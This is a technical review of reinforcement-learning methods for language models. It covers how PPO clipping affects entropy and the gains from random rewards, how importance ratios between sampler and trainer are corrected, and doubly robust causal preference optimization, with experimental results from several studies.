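A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is higher than 1. Such tokens are common. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that in a 3-billion-parameter model before training, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions.

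The limits move with each new batch, so clipping slows the rise of a rare token without preventing it. With enough training and rewards that consistently favour it, the token could still become the model's usual choice. If it started at a probability of 1% and rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would reach about 6% after ten batches and pass 50% after 22.

### What random rewards can isolate

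Random rewards don't depend on the response, so they can reveal changes caused by something other than the reward. Suppose each of four responses gets a reward of 1 or 0 from its own coin flip. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 produce GRPO scores of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite rewards are equally likely and produce the opposite scores, so without clipping, the gradients cancel on average.

With clipping, random positive and negative scores no longer cancel when a token's ratio is outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, positive scores have no effect but negative ones still push the token's probability down. Below 0.8, only the upward pushes remain. Clipping therefore tends to return a token to the band around its earlier probability. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only push it up on average. A token that starts at 0.02 is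 pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that this difference gradually concentrates probability on tokens that were already common.

Average behaviour can still change when the average gradient is zero. If a random step in one direction raises accuracy from 50% to 70% and the opposite step lowers it to 40%, the average afterwards is 55%. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive this effect in *Probe with Participation Trophies* from the size of the random updates and the curvature of the model's behaviour. They also prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must therefore come from something else, such as the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm, and clipping is only one possible cause.

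### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with several kinds of reward, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy after 300 steps.

| What training rewarded | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
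|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching a selected wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Responses chosen at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a behavior the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to about 96%. If accuracy for each kind of answer had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the improvement. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer by saying that it would use Python, which raised accuracy by 15 points.

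Random rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family and made some worse. Concentrating on a common habit helps only if the habit tends to produce correct answers. One version of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by turning it off in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted it from the loss. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which kept the ratios at 1. Code use and accuracy both rose in the runs with clipping, but the runs without it showed no reliable improvement over 650 steps.

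These comparisons don't rule out other explanations. The runs with altered batch sizes made one eighth as many updates, so the models had less opportunity to change. The runs without the clipping term varied widely with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy. Clipping may have made the improvement more reliable in this setup, but it wasn't necessary. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, in June 2025, but present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

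### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to contamination, meaning that the test problems had appeared in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

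They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. When they trained the Qwen model on these, correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

Part of the original gain may also come from formatting. The Qwen model scored much worse on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues wrapped the questions in its official chat template. Training with that template largely restored the accuracy the untrained model had without it.

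Contamination can explain why an increase on MATH-500 doesn't carry over to new problems, but not why random rewards would make memorised answers more frequent. Clipping could explain the higher frequency, since a memorised answer often consists of tokens to which the model already assigns very high probability. The two explanations are therefore compatible. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions postdate the model, Shao and colleagues found that the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which also suggests that memorisation matters.

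### How often clipping takes effect

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training with Shao and colleagues' main settings and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Over several runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found.

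Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything. This calculation compares typical sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from response to response and mostly cancels, so its total grows with the square root of the number of responses. A clipping bias could keep the same direction, and its total would then grow in proportion to the number of responses. If it were perfectly consistent and one seventeenth as large, its total would match that of the unclipped part after about 300 responses. The training runs are therefore better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than the calculation is.

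Chen and colleagues instead propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct. They measure the damage by comparing the total score that correct responses get under random rewards with what they would get under accurate ones. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is

n(G − n)/G.

For 16 responses, the average loss is 4 when half are correct and 3 when either 12 or 4 are correct, so it doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. A second result is that wrongly rewarded answers account for less of the loss in stronger models. But the expected loss equals everything that accurate rewards would have contributed, so correct responses have an average score of zero. The argument can explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

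Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved on MATH-500, while a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test did not improve as much. Contamination alone therefore isn't enough to produce the gain. It may still contribute, because they report signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and the distilled model's teacher.

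Training the distilled Llama model also showed why developers use clipping. Without clipping, accuracy rose 11 points to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but about 50 steps later the gradients became extremely large and performance collapsed.

### Clipping and the variety of outputs

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping affects entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible outputs. A low-entropy policy gives much the same response each time. In their random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so they reject the idea that lower entropy alone makes a model better.

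Park and colleagues find that the two clipping limits have opposite effects on variety. When one token has most of the probability, the tokens that cross either limit are usually rare. The upper limit reduces variety by blocking further increases in these tokens' probability, while the lower limit preserves it by blocking further decreases. With the limits at 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell.

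The proofs depend on one token dominating at each position. When training started from a network with random weights, whose predictions are almost uniform, entropy stayed about the same. In pretrained models, random rewards reduced entropy across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, although large gains in mathematical accuracy had appeared mainly in Qwen.

With accurate rewards, the upper clipping limit also lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Park and colleagues made identical copies of a model partway through training and varied only the clipping rule for the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy about three times as much as the lower limit raised it. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, removing each limit in turn. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three training runs.

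| Clipping | Accuracy on a single attempt | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit barely changed average accuracy but let the model solve more problems at least once. The 5-point difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs. DAPO uses the same idea, raising the upper limit while leaving the lower one unchanged.

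### When clipping is on but does nothing

Mao and colleagues show more directly that random rewards can improve a model even when clipping has no effect. They trained OLMo-2 checkpoints from different stages of development and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one group of 55 runs, clipping was on with ε = 0.2, but the logs recorded no token outside the clipping band in 27,500 steps. The model still improved in some of the runs with random rewards. In the later experiments, at least one token left the band in about 0.24% of steps.

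Clipping rarely acted in the random-reward experiments because they made only one update for each group of responses. The same clipping setting could matter much more in a system that makes eight updates per batch. To know whether clipping affected a run, researchers need to record how often it removed a gradient. The share of tokens with probability ratios outside the clipping band overstates this, because clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio is above the band and the advantage is positive, or below the band and the advantage is negative.

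The effect of random rewards depended heavily on the starting model. When applied to OLMo-2 at the end of its main pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 79.5 points for correct rewards. After another 5 billion tokens of more specialised training, the average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points, mostly because four of eight runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%. The effect also varied widely within this later stage, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 versions of the model.

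In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of a model on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because both versions were trained on the same number of wrongly rewarded answers.

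The results also depended on the prompts. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction may have led the model to practise a style of response that helped on the real problems.

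Some of these gains reflect the grading rule. Fifteen arithmetic runs with random rewards ended above 50% under a lenient rule that searched the response for a final number. All 15 fell below 50% when the answer had to appear on a separate line in the requested format, and 11 scored zero. The models had learned to produce more correct numbers, but often in the wrong format. Clipping also wasn't the only possible source of drift, because the loss included a small term that isn't guaranteed to average to zero under the sampling method used.

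*Checking the Checkers*, a review published in October 2026, still treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### What this could mean for human preferences

None of these experiments used human preferences. Shao et al., Wu et al. and Park et al. tested their claims on mathematics, as did Chen et al. in their main experiments. Mao et al. also found gains on programming and on questions about invented facts, but clipping was rarely active in their runs. So nobody has shown that clipping makes a model favour common opinions or writing styles.

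The clipping rule would work the same way with rewards from people. Suppose a randomly chosen annotator scores each group of responses, and 60% of annotators prefer a rare phrasing. Within the clipping band, the average update raises the phrasing's probability. Once the ratio exceeds 1.2, votes for the phrasing have no effect, while votes against it keep their full weight. This corresponds to giving votes for the phrasing a weight of zero in the label-weight formula for DPO. The average update then lowers the phrasing's probability unless every annotator prefers it.

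This reversal lasts only until the next batch resets the limits, so a consistent majority can still prevail after enough training. Preferences for responses that the starting model rarely gives are most at risk, especially if training ends early. If annotators are evenly divided, their votes give no consistent direction, as with random rewards. A drift towards common responses could then continue even with unlimited data, and the result would depend on how often the starting model gave each response as well as on the annotators.

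A KL penalty would oppose this drift, but neither Shao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used one. Park and colleagues included one in some random-reward runs and found that the two clipping limits still moved entropy in opposite directions. A direct test would vary the upper limit on prompts where people disagree and measure how often the model gives each group's preferred response. Average reward might not change, just as average accuracy hardly changed in Park and colleagues' experiment.

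### Clipping with several objectives

Preference training often combines several aims, such as accuracy, brevity and clarity, into one score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study why some aims get worse while the combined score improves. They prove that a small update without clipping improves an aim if responses that do well on it also tend to have higher combined scores, meaning that the covariance between the two scores, averaged over prompts, is positive.

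For an aim that a response either meets or misses, the covariance on one prompt is

p(1 − p) · ( average combined score when met − average combined score when missed ),

where p is the chance of meeting it. If correct answers are much longer than wrong ones, their loss on brevity can outweigh their gain on accuracy. The covariance is then negative, and training makes the model less accurate. Even when it is positive, it can be small. With the same difference in scores, an aim that the model meets 5% of the time has about a fifth of the covariance of one it meets half the time.

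Clipping removes some terms from the gradient, which makes a small covariance riskier. Lu and Jiang show that an aim doesn't get worse if clipping removes less than the improvement the unclipped update would have made. Suppose an unclipped update would improve brevity by 2 units and accuracy by 0.3, and clipping removes up to 0.5 units from each. Brevity still improves, but accuracy might not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so accuracy could still improve if the removed terms had little effect on it.

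Training aims can interfere with each other even without clipping. Lu and Jiang used REINFORCE, a simpler method with no clipping in its standard form, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine existing ways of combining accuracy, brevity and clarity. Eight improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth failed to learn. On a newer Qwen model of similar size, most of the nine improved all three.

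Their remedy, COVER, raises an aim's weight when the covariance between its reward and the clipped training weight falls below a target. On MATH-500, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights. On a programming benchmark, performance fell 9.0 points from its peak with COVER and 14.1 points without it. COVER responds to low covariance from any cause, so these gains don't measure how much harm clipping had done. Raising the weight of accuracy also changes the balance between the three aims, and a developer may have chosen that balance deliberately.

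## Truncated and masked ratios when sampler and trainer differ

On the first update after a model generates a new batch of responses, PPO's importance ratio often differs from 1 for some tokens, even though the policy hasn't changed yet. This happens because most training systems run the same model in two programs, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A sampler, such as vLLM, generates responses quickly, and a trainer, such as PyTorch's FSDP, calculates the gradients. Developers correct for the mismatch with a second ratio, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, and cap or mask that ratio when it becomes too large.

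### Why one model has two sets of probabilities

Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A sampler produces tokens one at a time while a trainer processes a whole response in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. Rounding is coarse in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

Wu and Xu measured these effects in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 questions. Processing 50 questions together instead of one at a time changed the most likely first token of the answer for 1% of the questions. When they sampled tokens in BF16 and recalculated the probabilities in 32-bit precision, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for about 12% of tokens. With weights compressed to 8 bits, it differed by more than 0.2 for 11% of tokens.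 If PPO took its starting probabilities from the 8-bit sampler, about one token in ten would be outside the usual clipping band before the first training update.

The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer selects. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the sampler and trainer selected the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of token positions. The standard deviation of the differences in raw token scores was more than four times as large as in a model without experts.

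The sampler may also be using old parameters, because many systems let it keep generating while the trainer updates them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this lag from the numerical differences. In its 40-step experiments, the numerical difference stayed about the same, while the lag of a sampler that was never updated grew by two orders of magnitude.

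### Why the exact correction is unstable

Write π for the trainer's policy and μ for the sampler's. The ratio is

ρ = π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

Multiplying each sampled response's gradient by the ratio ρ gives, on average, the gradient that the trainer's own samples would have given. But ρ for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The effective sample size is then 41% of the actual one for responses of 1,000 tokens, 3% for 4,000 tokens and 0.01% for 10,000, so when responses are long, a few of them would determine nearly the whole update.

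Without a correction for the mismatch, the error in the gradient can still grow with response length. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this error is at most proportional to the square of the length. In the paper's experiments, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 early in training, which raises that limit at least ninefold.

Many developers therefore give each token its own ratio. This is less noisy, but it corrects only the choice of the next token, not the preceding text, which still came from the sampler. Single tokens can also have extreme ratios. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues' upper bound on the error was more than twenty times as large with exact token ratios as with no correction. Tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratios' variance.

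### Truncation and masking

Truncated importance sampling replaces ρ with

min(ρ, C),

where C is the cap. Masked importance sampling uses

ρ if ρ ≤ C, and 0 otherwise.

Truncating ratios corresponds to capping patients' weights in a treatment study, and masking corresponds to trimming them. A truncated token still contributes to the gradient, unlike a token that PPO has clipped. Developers use both approaches. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent model whose training masks tokens with ratios above a threshold. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training that caps a token's importance ratio from above but lets it fall towards zero.

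Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.03, so the ratio is 3. Each method multiplies the sampler's probability by a different weight. The last column shows how strongly the average update raises the token's probability, compared with the exact correction. For that column, suppose this token earns a reward of 1, every other token earns 0, and training subtracts the sampler's average reward of 0.01.

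| Method | Weight | Counted as | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.01 | 34% |
| Exact ratio | 3 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Mask above 2 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The mask makes the model learn that the token is good a hundred times more slowly, which is much worse than no correction for this token. The model still learns this because training lowers the probability of the alternatives. The outcome also changes abruptly at the threshold, since the mask would count the token in full if the trainer's probability were 0.0199 but ignore it at 0.0201.

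*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows that, in a system where several model roles work together, a mask leaves the average update unchanged exactly when the gradients of the removed tokens, multiplied by the scores of their responses, average to zero. A mask that removes tokens unrelated to success would meet this condition, but one that removes the token in the example would not.

### A policy held near the sampler

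Wu and Xu prove an identity that shows what a clipped ratio averages over. If the ratio is clipped to a band from 1 − c to 1 + c, then

μ · clip( π/μ, 1 − c, 1 + c ) = clip( π, (1 − c)μ, (1 + c)μ ).

The left side is a token's total weight in the average, the chance of sampling it times its clipped ratio. Since μ is positive, multiplying by it preserves the order of the ratio and its two bounds, so μ can move inside the clip. Clipping the ratio therefore has the same effect as replacing the trainer's policy with one held within a band around the sampler's. In the example, c = 1 gives a band from 0 to 0.02, so the trainer's 0.03 is clipped to 0.02.

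The width of the band determines the target. The update averages over the sampler's policy when c = 0 and over the trainer's when the band is wide enough. Wu and Xu calculated the error for a fixed set of token scores. With BF16 sampling in vLLM, the error was about 3% of the gradient without correction and at most 0.15% with c = 0.2. With 8-bit weights, the same band reduced it only from 11% to 5%.

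The clipped values needn't add up to one, so rewarding every possible next token equally can change a policy that should stay the same. In the example, a cap of 2 leaves out 0.01 of the trainer's probability, so an equal positive reward for all tokens pushes the rare token down. The mask leaves out 0.03 and pushes it down three times as hard. *Sampler Replay* (2026) uses the term "drift" for this movement under a constant reward, and notes that importance sampling removes it but has high variance. Li, Zhou and Lan add that truncating the ratios of rare tokens brings part of the drift back. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt doesn't prevent drift, because the expected score of every continuation can still be positive partway through a response that is going well.

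The trainer's policy may also not be the right target. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out that users receive responses from an inference program like the sampler. Parameters that are best in the trainer may not be best there. Even an exact correction leaves this deployment gap, because it removes bias relative to the trainer's version of the model, which users don't use.

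### Which tokens lose weight

A fixed cap mostly affects tokens that the model considers unlikely. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token, and let ε be the trainer's log-odds minus the sampler's. Yu and colleagues show that

ρ = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε).

In the example, the log-odds gap ε is about 1.12. This gap gives a ratio of 3.0 when p is 0.03, 2.0 when p is 0.5, 1.2 when p is 0.9 and 1.02 when p is 0.99. If the gap stayed the same as the token became more likely, a mask that removes tokens with ratios above 2 would keep removing that token until the trainer's probability passed 51%.

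Yu and colleagues measured ε on about 12 million tokens and found that its spread hardly depended on p. They therefore cap the gap itself, a method they call calibrated importance sampling (CIS). This limits the ratio to 1 + λ(1 − p), with λ = 2.3 in their main experiments. The token in the example would count in full because its cap is 3.23. The cap for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.23.

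They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the benchmarks and three training runs.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
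| Cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Mask outside a fixed interval | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but on the first two its lead over the fixed mask is about half a point, within the typical variation between runs. The mask beats the cap on two of the three models, so its more drastic treatment of single tokens doesn't necessarily produce a worse model.

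In the diagnostics, CIS introduces less than half as much truncation bias as the fixed cap among tokens with probabilities below 0.3. It introduces more among confident tokens, but its overall bias is lower, at 0.0064 compared with 0.0078. Yu and colleagues also lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, which truncated 4.3% of tokens, close to CIS's 3.8%. Average accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%, far below where it started. They conclude that truncating a similar share of tokens does harm when those tokens are low-confidence. But the comparison doesn't match the weight removed. A cap of 1.13 would remove almost two thirds of the example token's weight, while CIS would remove none, so the low cap may also have failed because it removed more weight in total.

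Raising small ratios did even more damage. When Yu and colleagues added a lower limit to CIS, accuracy fell to 6.0%. The limit gives extra weight to tokens that the sampler produces more often than the trainer would. Their small ratios contribute almost nothing to the variance, so raising them adds bias without making training more stable.

These models learned from right-or-wrong rewards, so the results don't measure any effect on human preferences. A fixed cap would be more likely to affect an unusual phrasing than a common one, because an unusual phrasing tends to start with low-probability tokens. The phrasing would lose weight only where the trainer gave those tokens a much higher probability than the sampler did, regardless of which annotators liked it.

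### Reducing the mismatch itself

Qi and colleagues argue that developers should remove the mismatch by switching the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 stores numbers about eight times as precisely and covers a narrower range. To keep very small gradients within that range, developers multiply the loss by a large number before calculating gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues measured a mismatch over whole responses that was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

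The tests used 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved in 20–80% of attempts, so a reliable training method should reach nearly 100% on them. The results below come from two codebases.

- In BF16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% and 84%, then collapsed.
- With capped token ratios, it peaked at 82% and 88%, then also collapsed.
- Masking whole responses with large ratios prevented collapse, but training was slow and accuracy reached at most 95%.
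- In FP16, a plain policy gradient with the exact ratio reached 99%.

With FP16, the differences between the methods almost disappeared. Yu and colleagues found much less benefit from FP16, which alone scored within 0.3 points of no correction on all three models. Their uncorrected models all finished above their starting accuracy on average, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. FP16 also doesn't guarantee that the sampler and trainer select the same experts.

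Zhang and colleagues blame the learning process more than the number format. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a correction, the mismatch and the gradients both grew, and accuracy collapsed at about step 300. Most ratio corrections delayed the collapse but made the eventual drop in accuracy larger. Only capping token ratios prevented it. Qi and colleagues got a conflicting result, in which capping token ratios failed and masking responses worked. Because the two groups used different models and data, neither result shows that a correction is safe in general, but both show that truncation or masking can delay a collapse without preventing it.

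A learning rate one tenth as large limited the mismatch but slowed early progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the normal rate until shortly after responses suddenly become longer, then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of the normal rate. This stabilised training and raised the best accuracy for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A smaller learning rate doesn't reweight any tokens, so these gains suggest that part of the instability comes from how training amplifies errors.

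Li, Zhou and Lan describe such a feedback loop for samplers with old parameters. A biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. In one of their experiments, capping the ratios at 2 worked until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. By step 30, the model differed from one trained with an up-to-date sampler by 152 times the usual difference between repeated runs. They copy the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half.

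*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the drift directly, by subtracting the average gradient that the sampler's tokens would produce under a constant reward. When the sampler stored its record of earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, training with a mask collapsed late in the run, while training with a cap reached 51% and the new method reached 52%. With harsher compression, the cap reached 12% and the new method 30%. Because the new method uses no ratios, this result supports the view that drift causes much of the damage.

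### Click prediction and diffusion language models

The effect of a shifted target is hard to separate from the effect of unstable training in these experiments. Two studies in other settings come closer to separating the two.

Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, predicted clicks on items in an online shop. Their training data came from a system that showed some of its 80 items far more often than others, but they wanted predictions for a system that chose items at random. They weighted each record by 1/80 divided by the probability that the original system had shown the item. The largest weight was 12,500, and the effective sample size was 0.16% of the 12.4 million records. They kept these weights but clipped the gradient to a maximum size of 5. Each update used one record, so clipping reduced the influence of some records relative to others.

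Clipping can lower the predicted click rate because clicks are rare. Suppose a group of records has a weight of 100 and a true click rate of 0.5%. When the predicted rate is near zero, a record without a click has a gradient too small to be clipped, while a record with a click has a gradient of nearly 100, which is clipped to 5. The updates then balance at a predicted rate of about 0.025%, a twentieth of the true rate, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

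Suvorikova and colleagues chose the clipping limit in advance, then compared errors on 1.4 million separate records from a system that chose at random. They used the 95th percentile of the error over repeated runs, which emphasises bad outcomes. At the run length used to choose the limit, clipping reduced this error to 0.63 times the unclipped error. The ratio was 0.79 after 4.2 million updates and 1.89 after 33.6 million. A fixed shift in the target would be expected to produce this pattern because, as with capped propensity scores, more data reduces the noise but not the bias.

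The second study concerns diffusion language models, which start from a blank response and fill in its tokens in any order. Training estimates the probability of a finished response by hiding some of its tokens and having the model predict them. Here, "masking" a token means hiding it from the model, and only the hidden tokens count in the loss. Yu, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Masking*, preferentially hide tokens that the rest of the response largely determines, such as a value that follows from a visible equation. This makes prediction easier but gives those tokens more weight than uniform random masking would.

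To test whether the new weights explained the gains, they trained a variant that multiplied each hidden token's loss by its original chance of selection divided by its new one. At their strongest setting, the method raised accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 60.6% to 66.2%, and the variant reached 65.1%. On a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9% with the method and 36.8% with the variant. Most of the gain therefore remained without the extra weight on easy tokens. The correction doesn't fully restore the original objective, because it changes how much each token counts but not which other tokens the model sees when predicting it. The remaining gain could come from those more informative contexts, which would fit the researchers' explanation that the method works by setting better recovery tasks.

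The two results are compatible because the weights act on different things. In click prediction, clipping reduces the influence of clicks more than that of non-clicks, so it changes the best prediction even for a fully flexible model. In the diffusion study, the choice of hidden tokens doesn't depend on whether the response was right. Extra weight on easy tokens changes how much each token in a response contributes to training, but it doesn't systematically count successes less than failures. The diffusion experiments also compare models after a fixed amount of training, at which point better recovery tasks can matter more than a small shift in the target. They don't test whether that shift would eventually dominate, as it appears to have done in the longest click-prediction runs.

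Truncated token ratios partly resemble both cases. The ratio doesn't depend on the reward, so a cap treats a token the same in right and wrong responses. But if the truncated tokens tend to lead to better answers than their alternatives, the cap slows learning of those better answers. Unlike the effect of the fixed clipping limit in the click study, the cap's effect changes during training, because the ratio changes whenever the trainer's parameters change or the sampler receives new ones.

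## Causal estimators that try to keep the target fixed

Statisticians can also reduce noise without capping weights or dropping records. They define the average they want to estimate, predict outcomes with a model, and use the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. Several researchers have adapted this approach to preference training, although some of their implementations still limit the weights.

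### A prediction plus a weighted correction

Suppose a developer wants to know the average rating people would give to a new policy's responses, but has ratings only for an old policy's responses. A doubly robust estimate of that average takes four steps.

1. Train a model g that predicts the rating of any response.
2. Average its predictions over responses from the new policy.
3. For each rated response from the old policy, subtract the prediction from the actual rating. Multiply the difference by w, the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.
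4. Average these weighted differences and add the result to the average from step 2.

For example, suppose people give a short response a 6 and a long one a 4. The old policy writes each half the time, and the new policy writes the short one 80% of the time. The true average rating for the new policy is 5.6, and the correct weights are 1.6 for the short response and 0.4 for the long one.

- With the right weights and a wrong model that predicts 5 for both: 5 + 0.5 × 1.6 × (6 − 5) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 5.6.
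- With the right model and wrong weights of 1 for both: 5.6 + 0.5 × 1 × (6 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 × (4 − 4) = 5.6.

If both are wrong, the estimate is 5.0. Write p and q for the new and old policies' probabilities and m for the true average rating. The bias is then

Σ ( q(y) w(y) − p(y) ) · ( m(y) − g(y) ),

which multiplies the error in the weights by the error in the model. It is zero if either error is zero for every response. The estimate is also less noisy than plain weighting when g predicts well, because a large weight then multiplies a small difference instead of a whole rating.

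Capping a weight makes it wrong in this formula, so the estimator has to rely on the model being right. Without the cap, correct weights would also be enough. With a cap of 1.2, the estimate stays at 5.6 if the model is right but falls to 5.4 if the model predicts 5 for both.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate how a specified population would rate an AI system. It makes predictions using simulated ratings from AI personas, then corrects those predictions with a reweighted sample of human ratings.

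### Causal preference optimization

An early version for training language models comes from Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. Each record in their data holds one text and one reader's numerical response, rather than a pair of responses. For a language model f and a population of readers G, their target is

V(f) = E over texts x from f, and readers u from G, of Y_u(x),

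where Y_u(x) is the response that reader u would give to text x, whether or not they ever read it. This differs from the average rating in ordinary online data because readers choose what to read. People who seek out hateful posts also tend to rate them favourably, so a model trained on those ratings could learn that hateful text is popular. Assigning texts to readers at random removes this problem.

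Causal preference optimization (CPO) multiplies each response by f(x)/R(x), where R(x) is the probability that the study assigned text x. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model g:

V(f) = E_R[ (f(x)/R(x)) · (Y − g(x)) ] + E_f[ g(x) ].

Lin and colleagues show that PPO's policy objective, without clipping, corresponds to E_f[ g(x) ] alone, with the reward model as g. That objective does not correct the reward model's errors, whereas DR-CPO uses randomised data to correct them. Because researchers know R in a randomised study, they can train g on non-random data without biasing the estimate.

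This guarantee requires overlap, meaning that f can write only texts that the study could have assigned. Lin and colleagues think overlap is unlikely to be a problem once f has been fine-tuned on similar texts. But in their example, each reader gets one of n existing texts, so R is 1/n for those texts and zero for everything else. Any model that can write a new text violates overlap. CPO's estimate becomes the sum of f(x) · Y over the existing texts, which treats every new text as having an outcome of zero. DR-CPO instead relies on g for the new texts, with no data to correct it.

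In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replace R with probabilities from a language model fine-tuned on the study's texts. This gives new texts a positive probability, but the weights are correct only if the model's probabilities are. The paper doesn't describe clipping the ratios, but training uses batches of four texts and limits the size of the gradient to 1, so a batch with a very large ratio can count for less than its weights imply. As in the click-prediction study, this could shift the target even if the ratios were exact.

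Lin and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B with two datasets. One contains social media comments that annotators labelled as hateful or not. The other contains short arguments about the 2019–20 Hong Kong protests, with readers' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much the United States should support the protesters. GPT-4 chose between texts for 2,000 prompts per dataset.

| Comparison | Win rate, hate speech | Win rate, Hong Kong |
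|---|---|---|
| CPO against outcome model only | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against outcome model only | 56.0% | 48.2% |
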